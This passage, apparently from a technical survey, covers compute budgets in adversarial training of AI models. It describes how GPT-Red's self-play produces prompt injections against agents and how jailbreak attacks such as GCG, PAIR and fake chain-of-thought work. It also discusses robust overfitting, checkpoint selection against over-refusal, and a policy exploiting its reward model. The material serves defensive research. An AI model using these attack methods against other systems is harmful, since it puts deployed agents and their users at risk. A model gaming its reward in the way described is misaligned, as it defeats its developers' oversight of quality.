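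Even with a slope of 0.5, more training always increases the compute an attack needs. The slope also does not show which side uses more compute in total, because $D$ covers a training run that protects every input and $A$ covers an attack on just one. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to attack about 50 inputs for each success. In the first row, that takes 500 units, five times what the defender used.

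The slope was even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from those in training, for example when the adversarial string was placed 90% of the way through the text. Using more compute to train on suffixes may do little against strings placed before the text, which no model resisted reliably.

### Why larger models may help the defender

The curves for larger models lay further up and to the left, so attacks required more compute for a given share of compute spent on defense. In the invented example with a slope of 0.5, if a larger model triples $c$, the attacker would need 60 units per input instead of 20 against 400 units of defense compute. The smaller model would need 3,600 units of defense compute to raise the attacker's requirement to 60.

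Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, because attackers still had the advantage at every model size in the study.

Larger models needed more compute to harden in absolute terms. They reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but each round used more compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed the study's public data with a preregistered method to measure how quickly the required compute grows with model size. The main analysis covered eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters on the spam task. It measured how much compute each defender needed to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack down to 10% and keep it there at the next evaluated checkpoint.

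If $N$ is the number of parameters, the compute needed grew as

$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training. Its pretraining, the initial training on general text, took ten times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, the cost of reaching the target fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

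The attacker's compute use grew faster than the defender's, and the defender's share of compute fell. Running 128 steps against a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute.

The exponent of 0.60 may be too low because smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which Canale thinks probably increased the compute they needed. Among the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The target also measured resistance to the kind of attack the defenders had trained on.

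Defenders that trained on random strings of tokens never reached the target against GCG. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, even though the smallest defenders trained for up to 250 rounds. The random attack was allowed 1,024 to 2,048 tries per example, which is at least about as many model runs as an 8-step GCG search, so the difference in results cannot come only from the amount of search. Developers with a weak search method should try to improve it before adding more rounds.

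### GPT-Red and the case for a large attack budget

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues put far more compute into the attacker. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that looks for prompt injections that work against AI agents. Its training started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

The attacker learned through self-play, in which it and a varied group of defenders trained at the same time. Each iteration had five stages:

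1. The system selects a task, such as writing a report from web searches, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It selects a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result, and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
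5. The defender continues its task with a valid attack in place. The attacker earns reward for achieving the harmful goal, and the defender for resisting and completing its task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

The defender therefore could not earn full reward just by refusing to work. The test drafts in stage 3 also let the attacker get more from each query. In a separate test, an untrained attacker had more successes when it revised drafts in response to the defender than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

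In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker was worthwhile. They trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model with a prompt, a frozen model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct prompt injections, in which a chat message tries to override higher-priority instructions. This agrees with the result for AdvGame but not with the one for MAGIC, whose fixed attacker was already skilled.

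In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender did better against that defender but worse against others, and it was more prone to collapse. Using many defenders with different strengths rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weakness. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked against one often failed against others.

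Running several defenders leaves less compute for the attacker, but it may be more useful than training the attacker longer against one. Tava's attacker, which faced a single defender, became more repetitive even as its success rate rose. Giving that attacker more compute might only have produced more copies of the same attack.

### Weaker attacks for training, stronger ones for testing

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. They ran each attack in a set several times against a defender to measure how often it succeeded. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the set and kept the stronger half for testing.

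The defender might have learned the most from the strongest attacks, but keeping them out of training lets the researchers test whether resistance to weaker attacks carries over to stronger ones. Because GPT-Red generated both the training and test attacks, the test can't reveal weaknesses that GPT-Red never found. The researchers therefore also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which an AI agent works with software files and tools.

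In some of the GPT-5.6 tests, GPT-Red wrote new attacks while querying the model, and in the others the researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks.

| Test | Kind of attack | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections, hidden in material that the agent reads | Adaptive | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections, sent as chat messages | Adaptive | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks and held-out tasks | Fixed set | GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
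| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Fixed set | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human-written attacks from a 2025 competition | Fixed set | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Known injections through connected apps | Fixed set | The August version of GPT-5.6 resisted 100% |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, and the last row from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026). Fake chain-of-thought attacks imitate the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as part of that reasoning.

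The two kinds of test are hard to compare. The fixed sets of held-out attacks produced higher failure rates than the adaptive tests, partly because they included attacks the researchers had selected for their strength. The last row provides little evidence of progress, since the older GPT-5.3 Instant already resisted 99.8% of those attacks.

A low success rate per attempt can also leave a determined attacker with a good chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, a 4% rate would give a 56% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a 0.05% rate would give a 39% chance in 1,000 attempts. Each attempt includes the attacker's test drafts, so the attacker would need considerably more than 20 or 1,000 queries. These figures don't account for any system-level safeguards.

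GPT-Red could revise its drafts in response to GPT-5.6, but its training had ended before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. In the Go experiment, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers but then lost most of its 512-visit games to an attacker that had trained against it. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore be a harder test than GPT-Red.

The gains were also limited to the kinds of attack that received most of the compute. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images. In a separate test of multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as its recent predecessors. The company calls these results directional because it is still changing the test. They provide no evidence that heavy training against prompt injection made the model better at resisting jailbreaks.

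OpenAI tested general capabilities and over-refusal. Its announcement says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the added robustness did not come from refusing more work.

### What a risk-compute curve adds

An attack success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that works on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead plots the success rate against the compute the attacker has used.

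Suppose an attacker may take up to $\lambda$ steps on each harmful request. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which it succeeds within that limit, and let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average compute it uses per request, with each search stopping at its first success. The risk-compute curve plots $R(\lambda)$ against $\bar C(\lambda)$ as $\lambda$ increases. One summary figure is the compute at which the curve reaches 50%. Another is the average height of the curve divided by the compute used, which is higher for attacks that succeed with little compute.

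The study tested ten open models with three attacks on 200 harmful requests, allowing at most ten steps. The attacks were JailBroken, which applies ready-made templates, such as role-play or an encoding that disguises the request; PAIR, which rewrites failed prompts; and GCG. The table gives compute in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Defender | Attack | Success within ten steps | Compute to reach 50% success |
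|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | PAIR | 98% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | PAIR | 75% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | GCG | 67% | 189.0 |

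GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker would choose JailBroken's templates, so the smaller increase matters more. Much of GCG's 20-fold increase comes from the model's size, because each step against a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much compute, and the attack needed only slightly more steps.

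Which of two models is safer can also depend on the attacker's compute budget. Against PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3-4B was safer at low budgets, while the version with extra safety training was safer at high ones. A test at a single small budget would have favored the wrong model for a developer worried about persistent attackers. The safety training also made the model easier to attack with GCG, which Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute to training on attacks written in natural language.

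Plotting attack success against compute can show when more compute has stopped helping. The researchers optimized suffixes on a small Qwen2.5 model and used them against the much larger Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly, then leveled off at about 15%. The attacker got some successes with a fraction of the usual compute, but continuing the same search was unlikely to produce many more. A single measurement of 15% would not have shown whether the attack was still improving.

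The average also obscures differences between types of harm. For the model with extra safety training, the compute needed to reach 50% under JailBroken varied about fivefold between categories. Harassment requests took the most compute and cybercrime requests the least, so a developer who relied on the average would overestimate the protection against cybercrime.

These curves cover only ten steps of GCG, which is very short for a serious attack. Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128 steps in their tests. "Not reached" means the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps, but a longer search might. The study also did not use attacks designed to counter a particular defense, which often succeed where standard attacks fail.

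### Does more compute favor the defender?

There is good evidence that more compute can increase robustness. Additional rounds of adversarial training lowered attack success in the classifiers, and each new GPT model resisted GPT-Red better than the one before. But attackers retain a compute advantage, and the evidence for this is also good. The offense-defense slope was below 1 at every model size, and in Go a fresh attacker beat the hardened defender with about a fifth of the compute used to harden it.

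Both can be true, because they assume different things about the attacker's budget. If the budget stays fixed, more defense compute lowers the attack success rate. If it grows in step with the defender's, a slope below 1 means the success rate rises. Developers therefore need to estimate how much compute attackers can afford, and should revise the estimate as compute gets cheaper.

Model size also matters. A developer who must harden one particular model is limited to that model's slope. A company that is going to build larger models anyway can benefit from the shift between curves without counting pretraining as compute spent on defense. The favorable estimate from Canale compares hardening with pretraining on this basis, so it is less reassuring for a developer who would have to train a larger model solely to make it safer.

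The best division of compute also depends heavily on whether a successful attack can be reused. The offense-defense plot measures the compute used to attack each input separately. If a single prompt works on thousands of requests, an attack that took a lot of compute to find takes little per request. If the developer detects and patches each attack after its first use, the attacker has to search for a new one each time.

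All the optimistic results weaken when attackers use methods the defender wasn't trained against. The clearest example is the failure against strings placed before the text, and the unchanged jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 may be another. Extra training also doesn't help unless it targets the relevant attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model, at three successive stages of post-training. The JailBroken attack's success rate rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%, as later stages focused on preferred answers and on tasks with checkable solutions.

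Defenders can also use more compute each time a model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with models that interpret images and found that the extra compute helped mainly when attacked images stayed close to the training data. When attackers could change each pixel by at most 16/255, it helped even models without adversarial training. Unlike a training run, this defense uses extra compute for every answer, so developers have to compare that amount with the compute an attacker uses per attempt.

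Together, the results support using more compute for adversarial training when developers can specify the attacks they expect and the attackers' budgets. They do not show that any amount of defense compute will protect a model from attackers in general.

### Setting the budget

Developers can base a stopping rule on how much compute an attacker needs. They can continue training until held-out attacks need more compute per success than the result is likely to be worth to an attacker, rather than stopping after a set number of GPU-hours. They should apply the rule to the successful attack that needs the least compute, because making GCG require more compute does little if a template still works. They also need a hard limit on total compute, since a model may never reach the target.

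No experiment here establishes the best ratio of attack compute to defense compute. A developer can look for one by running short trials with the same total budget, some with longer searches and fewer rounds and others with shorter searches and more rounds. The developer should compare the resulting defenders on held-out attacks, because comparing them on the training attack would favor whichever defender had overfitted to it.

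The budget also has to leave compute for testing the finished defender. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The company planned to continue automated red-teaming after release.

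## Which version of the defender to keep

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and developers usually release only one. In adversarial training, the last checkpoint is often less robust than one from much earlier in the run.

### Robust overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Large neural networks overfit surprisingly little in ordinary training, so developers commonly train them for as long as possible. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on new ones, which they named robust overfitting. True quality can also peak and then fall when a model trains against an imperfect reward.

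They studied it on four image datasets, measuring robust error on test images throughout training. The table shows their results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

| Images | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

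On CIFAR-10, error was lowest just after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Error then rose. Smoother schedules did not prevent this rise, and their lowest error was higher. Wider networks were more robust overall but also overfitted.

These results changed how researchers judged newer training methods. One of the best known, TRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and its creators had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, its robust error was 42.3% under the same version of the attack. Under a slightly different version, PGD training reached 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%. The TRADES result also depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end, robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

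On a smaller network, keeping the checkpoint that did best on validation images gave a robust error of 46.9%. The other usual remedies for overfitting all did worse when training ran to the end. Two kinds of penalty on large parameters gave 53.0% and 55.2%, blanking out part of each image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Combining these remedies with early stopping improved on early stopping alone by less than half a percentage point at best. Only extra data gave a clear improvement, with the best checkpoint reaching 40.2% after 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier were added.

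Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 classifiers of the same design, using six methods with ten random starting points each. At their peak, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a much larger design, the number was 1,559. Their analysis of a simplified network suggests that if a network continues to be trained to give confident answers on such images, it memorizes irrelevant noise in them, which eventually outweighs the useful patterns it has learned.

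The choice of checkpoint can also affect later models. Lee and Chung trained new classifiers to imitate the outputs of an earlier one. Imitating its best checkpoint reduced overfitting, while imitating its last checkpoint made it worse.

According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), overfitting is also more severe when the attacker may change pixels by up to 8/255 than when the limit is 2/255.

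### How extra data moved the best checkpoint

The exception that Rice and colleagues found became the basis for different advice. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) supplemented CIFAR-10 with images generated by a diffusion model. They trained each classifier for 400 epochs and used PGD on validation images to select the best checkpoint. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

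| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.3% | 64.2% |

In another set of runs, with larger batches, the best checkpoint without generated images came at epoch 86 of 400. With 20 million generated images, it came at epoch 370, and the last checkpoint did slightly better than that one under AutoAttack. Extending training with generated images from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%, but doubling the run to 800 epochs without them did not help.

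Every epoch covered 50,000 images, so the classifiers trained with generated data saw fewer repeats without seeing more images in total. In the 400-epoch run with 20 million generated images, four-fifths of each epoch was generated, or 16 million draws over the whole run. The average generated image therefore appeared less than once, and each original image appeared about 80 times instead of 400.

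Later work scaled this approach up. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 500 million samples.

Early stopping still matters when data is limited. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard optimizer, and robust accuracy fell from 45.8% at the selected checkpoint to 41.7% at the last. Some newer methods avoid this decline without extra data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one, BETA-AT, whose best and last checkpoints perform about equally well. BETA-AT clearly beats older methods when each method's last checkpoint is used, but only matches them when each method's best checkpoint is used.

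With very little data, adversarial training may not help at any point. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied attacks that visibly hide part of the evidence, such as placing a small black square on the image. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a higher robust error than ordinary training. Developers with few examples should therefore include the ordinarily trained model among the candidates.

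### Whether language models overfit in the same way

Evidence from language models is more limited. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) give the most detailed record in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. In each iteration, they made about 228,000 attempts to get the current model to comply with 100 harmful requests. They then trained the model to respond to each successful attack as it would have responded to the plain request. They tested it on 100 other harmful requests, counting a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. They also measured how many of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest it answered. These prompts are worded to resemble harmful ones, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process.

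The table shows the iterations of Llama-3-8B that received the full test. Iteration 0 is the original model.

| Iteration | Successful attacks on training requests | Test requests broken | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,566 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 1,856 | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 88 | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 25 | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 | 1 | 8% | 44.0% |
| 9 | 2 | 14% | 43.2% |
| 10 | Not measured | 16% | 44.4% |

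After iteration 7, the share of test requests broken doubled even though almost no attack on the training requests still worked. This is weak evidence of robust overfitting because it comes from a single run, and a difference of eight requests out of 100 could easily be chance. Most of the increase came from sampling 1,000 answers to each unmodified request, and the success rate of this method had already gone up and down earlier in the run.

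The training log is also evidence against overfitting. Each iteration ended early if five updates in a row produced no harmful answer to learn from. The last two iterations stopped at the fifth update, so they apparently had no harmful answers to train on. A model can hardly overfit to attacks it is no longer training on, so the later rise may be mostly noise.

More varied data seems to help language models, as it does image classifiers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used a diffusion language model to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. When they increased the number of prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16, the success rate of this kind of attack on new behaviors fell from 54% to 22%. They did not report how robustness changed during training, so the result does not show whether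 extra prompts make early stopping less necessary.

### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

Most developers of image classifiers now use some version of the following procedure, and it needs few changes for language models.

1. **Split the examples.** Set aside validation examples for choosing the checkpoint and test examples for measuring it afterwards. For a language model, these should be different harmful goals, because new wordings of the training goals would be too easy.
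2. **Choose separate attacks.** The validation attack should be stronger than the training attack, or of a different kind. Reserve the strongest attacks for the final test.
3. **Set an interval.** Save and score a checkpoint at regular points, such as after every epoch or every round.
4. **Set the patience.** This is the number of checks without improvement that the developers will accept before they halt training.
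5. **Select, then test once.** Keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, run the reserved attacks on the test examples and report that result.

The validation set can be fairly small. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to select a checkpoint. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Validating with the training attack would miss the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

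For image classifiers, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) follows the usual practice of running PGD on validation images after every epoch, then testing the finished models with AutoAttack and a stronger version of PGD. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) likewise keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data. Full tests of language models take more compute, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran all their attacks on some iterations and only repeated sampling on the others. Repeated sampling alone can track progress, but it can miss changes in resistance to the other attacks.

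Patience saves compute when the best checkpoint comes early. In the run by Wang and colleagues that peaked at epoch 86, a patience of 30 epochs would have ended training at epoch 116 and saved 71% of the planned epochs. But the same rule can stop training too soon. Rice and colleagues saw a sudden improvement when the learning rate fell at epoch 100, which a run stopped on a plateau at epoch 95 would have missed. Patience should therefore last beyond the next planned cut in the learning rate. If the rate declines until the final epoch, or the training data is plentiful, it is safer to finish the run and then choose among the saved checkpoints.

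### How choosing by one attack biases the result

A checkpoint can score well in validation because it is more robust in general or because it happens to resist the validation attack. The score does not separate these two causes, so a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to favor checkpoints with some special resistance to that attack.

Yan and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier with Muon, a newer optimizer, and chose the checkpoint by its resistance to attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The other two attacks below limit the total change to the image, measured in different ways.

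| Test | Selected checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| Limit on each pixel's change | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Limit on the sum of squared changes | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| Limit on the sum of absolute changes | 10.2% | 6.0% |

The selected checkpoint was only 0.2 points better under the kind of attack used to choose it, and almost eight points worse on clean images. A developer who had validated with the squared-change attack would probably have kept the last checkpoint. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which used a small validation subset, may have biased the selection. When two checkpoints are this close, developers should use clean accuracy or a second attack to choose between them.

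The same bias affects comparisons between defenses for language models. The table shows the attack success rates that Hu and colleagues measured on three defended versions of Llama-3-8B. In the inpainting attack, a diffusion model writes the prompts. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the study's five attacks succeeded.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
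| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

A developer who tested only with GCG would choose Circuit Breakers, and one who tested only with PAIR would choose MixAT. DAT is clearly ahead when all the attacks are taken together. However, DAT is Hu and colleagues' own method, and its training included Inpainting prompts for other requests, so Inpainting was not a held-out attack for it.

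Two versions of the same attack can give very different results. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested DAT with their own implementation of PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of requests, compared with 8% in the original test. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 36% to 47%. DAT was less robust than the original test suggested, but still more robust than Circuit Breakers, for which that share was 98%.

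Developers can reduce the bias by validating with a combination of attacks, such as AutoAttack. If that takes too much compute at every check, they can use one fast attack to pick the best few checkpoints, then use a stronger set of attacks to choose among them. They still need to reserve at least one kind of attack for the final test, because testing with an attack that influenced the choice will tend to overestimate the checkpoint's robustness.

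For standard image classifiers, one attack is often enough to choose the checkpoint. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the checkpoint chosen with PGD was never more than 0.3 points worse under AutoAttack than the last checkpoint. In the runs without generated data, it was nine or ten points better.

### Why the best validation score is too high

Selection inflates the winning score even when the attack is a good one. Suppose that a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, and measures each on 1,000 independent examples. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

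$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ percentage points}.$$

The highest of 20 such scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

$$50+1.87\times 1.58\approx 53.$$

The developer would therefore expect a best score of about 53%, even though no checkpoint is better than any other. The chance that at least one scores 52% or higher is about 90%. The selected checkpoint's expected score on fresh examples is 50%.

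Measuring each checkpoint on 10,000 examples would reduce the expected inflation from 3 points to about 0.9. Scoring every checkpoint on the same examples also reduces it, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. This may partly explain why Rice and colleagues gained only 0.2 points by choosing a checkpoint on the test set.

Tests of language models often use far fewer examples. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reported iteration 7 of Llama because it had the lowest attack success rate among the fully tested iterations, and they measured that rate on the same 100 requests they used to choose it. If iterations 7, 9 and 10 were equally robust, with a true rate of 13%, the lowest of three independent measurements would average about 10%. The reported 8% may therefore be too low, though the drop from the original model's 100% is far too large for selection to explain.

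The same inflation occurs when developers repeatedly test a finished model and report its best result. In both cases, developers can correct it by taking a final measurement on data they didn't use to make the choice.

### Stopping when the defender refuses too much

A language model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so attack success rate should not be the only criterion for choosing a checkpoint. Developers can set limits on over-refusal and lost capability, discard the checkpoints that exceed either limit, and keep the remaining checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate.

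In the invented example below, an attacker and a defender train for ten rounds. Capability is the share of ordinary test questions that the defender answers correctly.

| Round | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3% | 80% |
| 2 | 35% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% | 79% |
| 6 | 12% | 14% | 78% |
| 8 | 9% | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 45% | 74% |

Different limits lead to different choices:

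| Limits | Round to keep | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8% |
| At most 30% refused | 8 | 9% |
| At most 15% refused | 6 | 12% |
| At most 15% refused and at most one point of capability lost | 4 | 20% |
| At most 5% refused | 2 | 35% |

Going from round 8 to round 10 lowers attack success by one point and raises refusals by 18, which few developers would accept. Between rounds 2 and 4, attack success falls by 15 points and refusals rise by only three. The right limit on refusals depends on what the defender is for. A general assistant loses much of its value if it refuses one harmless request in seven, but the operator of a narrow tool that handles dangerous material might accept that rate. Developers should set their limits before they see the results.

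The two limits need separate tests. In a comparison experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama on fixed examples of safe answers and stopped when none of 227,944 attacks on the training requests succeeded. The resulting model scored 63.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 63.8% for the original. But it answered only 3.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

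An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between kinds of prompts. The defender in *CHASE* (2026) answered more than 60% of harmless prompts in factual categories but only 24% of those that used figurative language. It also refused most harmless requests set in games or stories, because many of the attacks in its training used fictional framings. A developer of a writing assistant would need a separate limit on the refusal rate for such requests.

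The harmless prompts must also stay out of training. Circuit Breakers had the highest XSTest score of any defense in Hu and colleagues' comparison, answering 67% of the prompts, but its training had included XSTest. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoided this by training on harmless prompts from other collections.

Developers should be careful about halting a run the first time over-refusal exceeds a limit, because it can fall again. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, it answered 25.6% of harmless prompts after iteration 3 and 31.2% after iteration 5, while the share of test requests on which attacks succeeded fell from 22% to 14%. A developer who required at least 30% answered and halted at iteration 3 would have missed a later checkpoint that met the limit and was more robust. The change in refusals may be partly chance, since the over-refusal test has only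 250 prompts.

Sometimes no checkpoint is good enough. If a developer had required the Llama defender to answer at least 70% of harmless prompts, iteration 1 would have been the only trained version to qualify, and attackers could still break it on 93% of test requests. No stopping rule can fix that, so the developer would have to change the training itself. One effective change is to train on harmless prompts as well as attacks, so that the model keeps answering harmless prompts as it did before. In a one-iteration experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, this addition raised the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered from none to 75.6%, but the trade-off remained, since the share of test requests that attackers broke also rose from 1% to 98%.

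## When to stop optimizing against a learned reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, so that it can score new answers by how much people would prefer them. They then train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. Because this also reinforces answers that the reward model overrates, the policy acts as an unintended attacker against the reward model.

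Suppose longer answers were usually better in the human comparisons. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps raising its score, first by adding useful detail, which improves the answers, and later by padding, which makes them worse.

### A stand-in for human judgment

Finding the point where quality peaks would take human ratings at many stages of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a design that most later studies have copied. They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the policy's answers really were.

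They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy $\pi_0$, they used the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

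The KL divergence is zero if the optimized policy $\pi$ gives every answer $y$ as often as the original policy did, and it grows as $\pi$ favors answers that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured relative to the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

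The coefficient $a$ mainly reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ mainly reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so quality declined more slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores and found that the second curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But the policies in the 2022 study were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

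### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$a-2bd=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{a}{2b}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{a/b-1}.$$

With invented coefficients of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d^*=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Quality would not fall back to its starting level until 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples, so under this curve best-of-n sampling would rarely leave quality worse than where it started.

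For reinforcement learning, suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.4$. The gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d^*=e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping at half that divergence would lose about 5% of the gain, and stopping at twice that divergence would lose about 8%. At ten times that divergence, the policy would be worse than before training.

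The peak's position is harder to predict for reinforcement learning because $a/b$ appears in an exponent. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from about 20 to 41 nats. Developers also cannot reuse a KL limit from best-of-n sampling for reinforcement learning, or the reverse, because in the experiments reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar change in quality.

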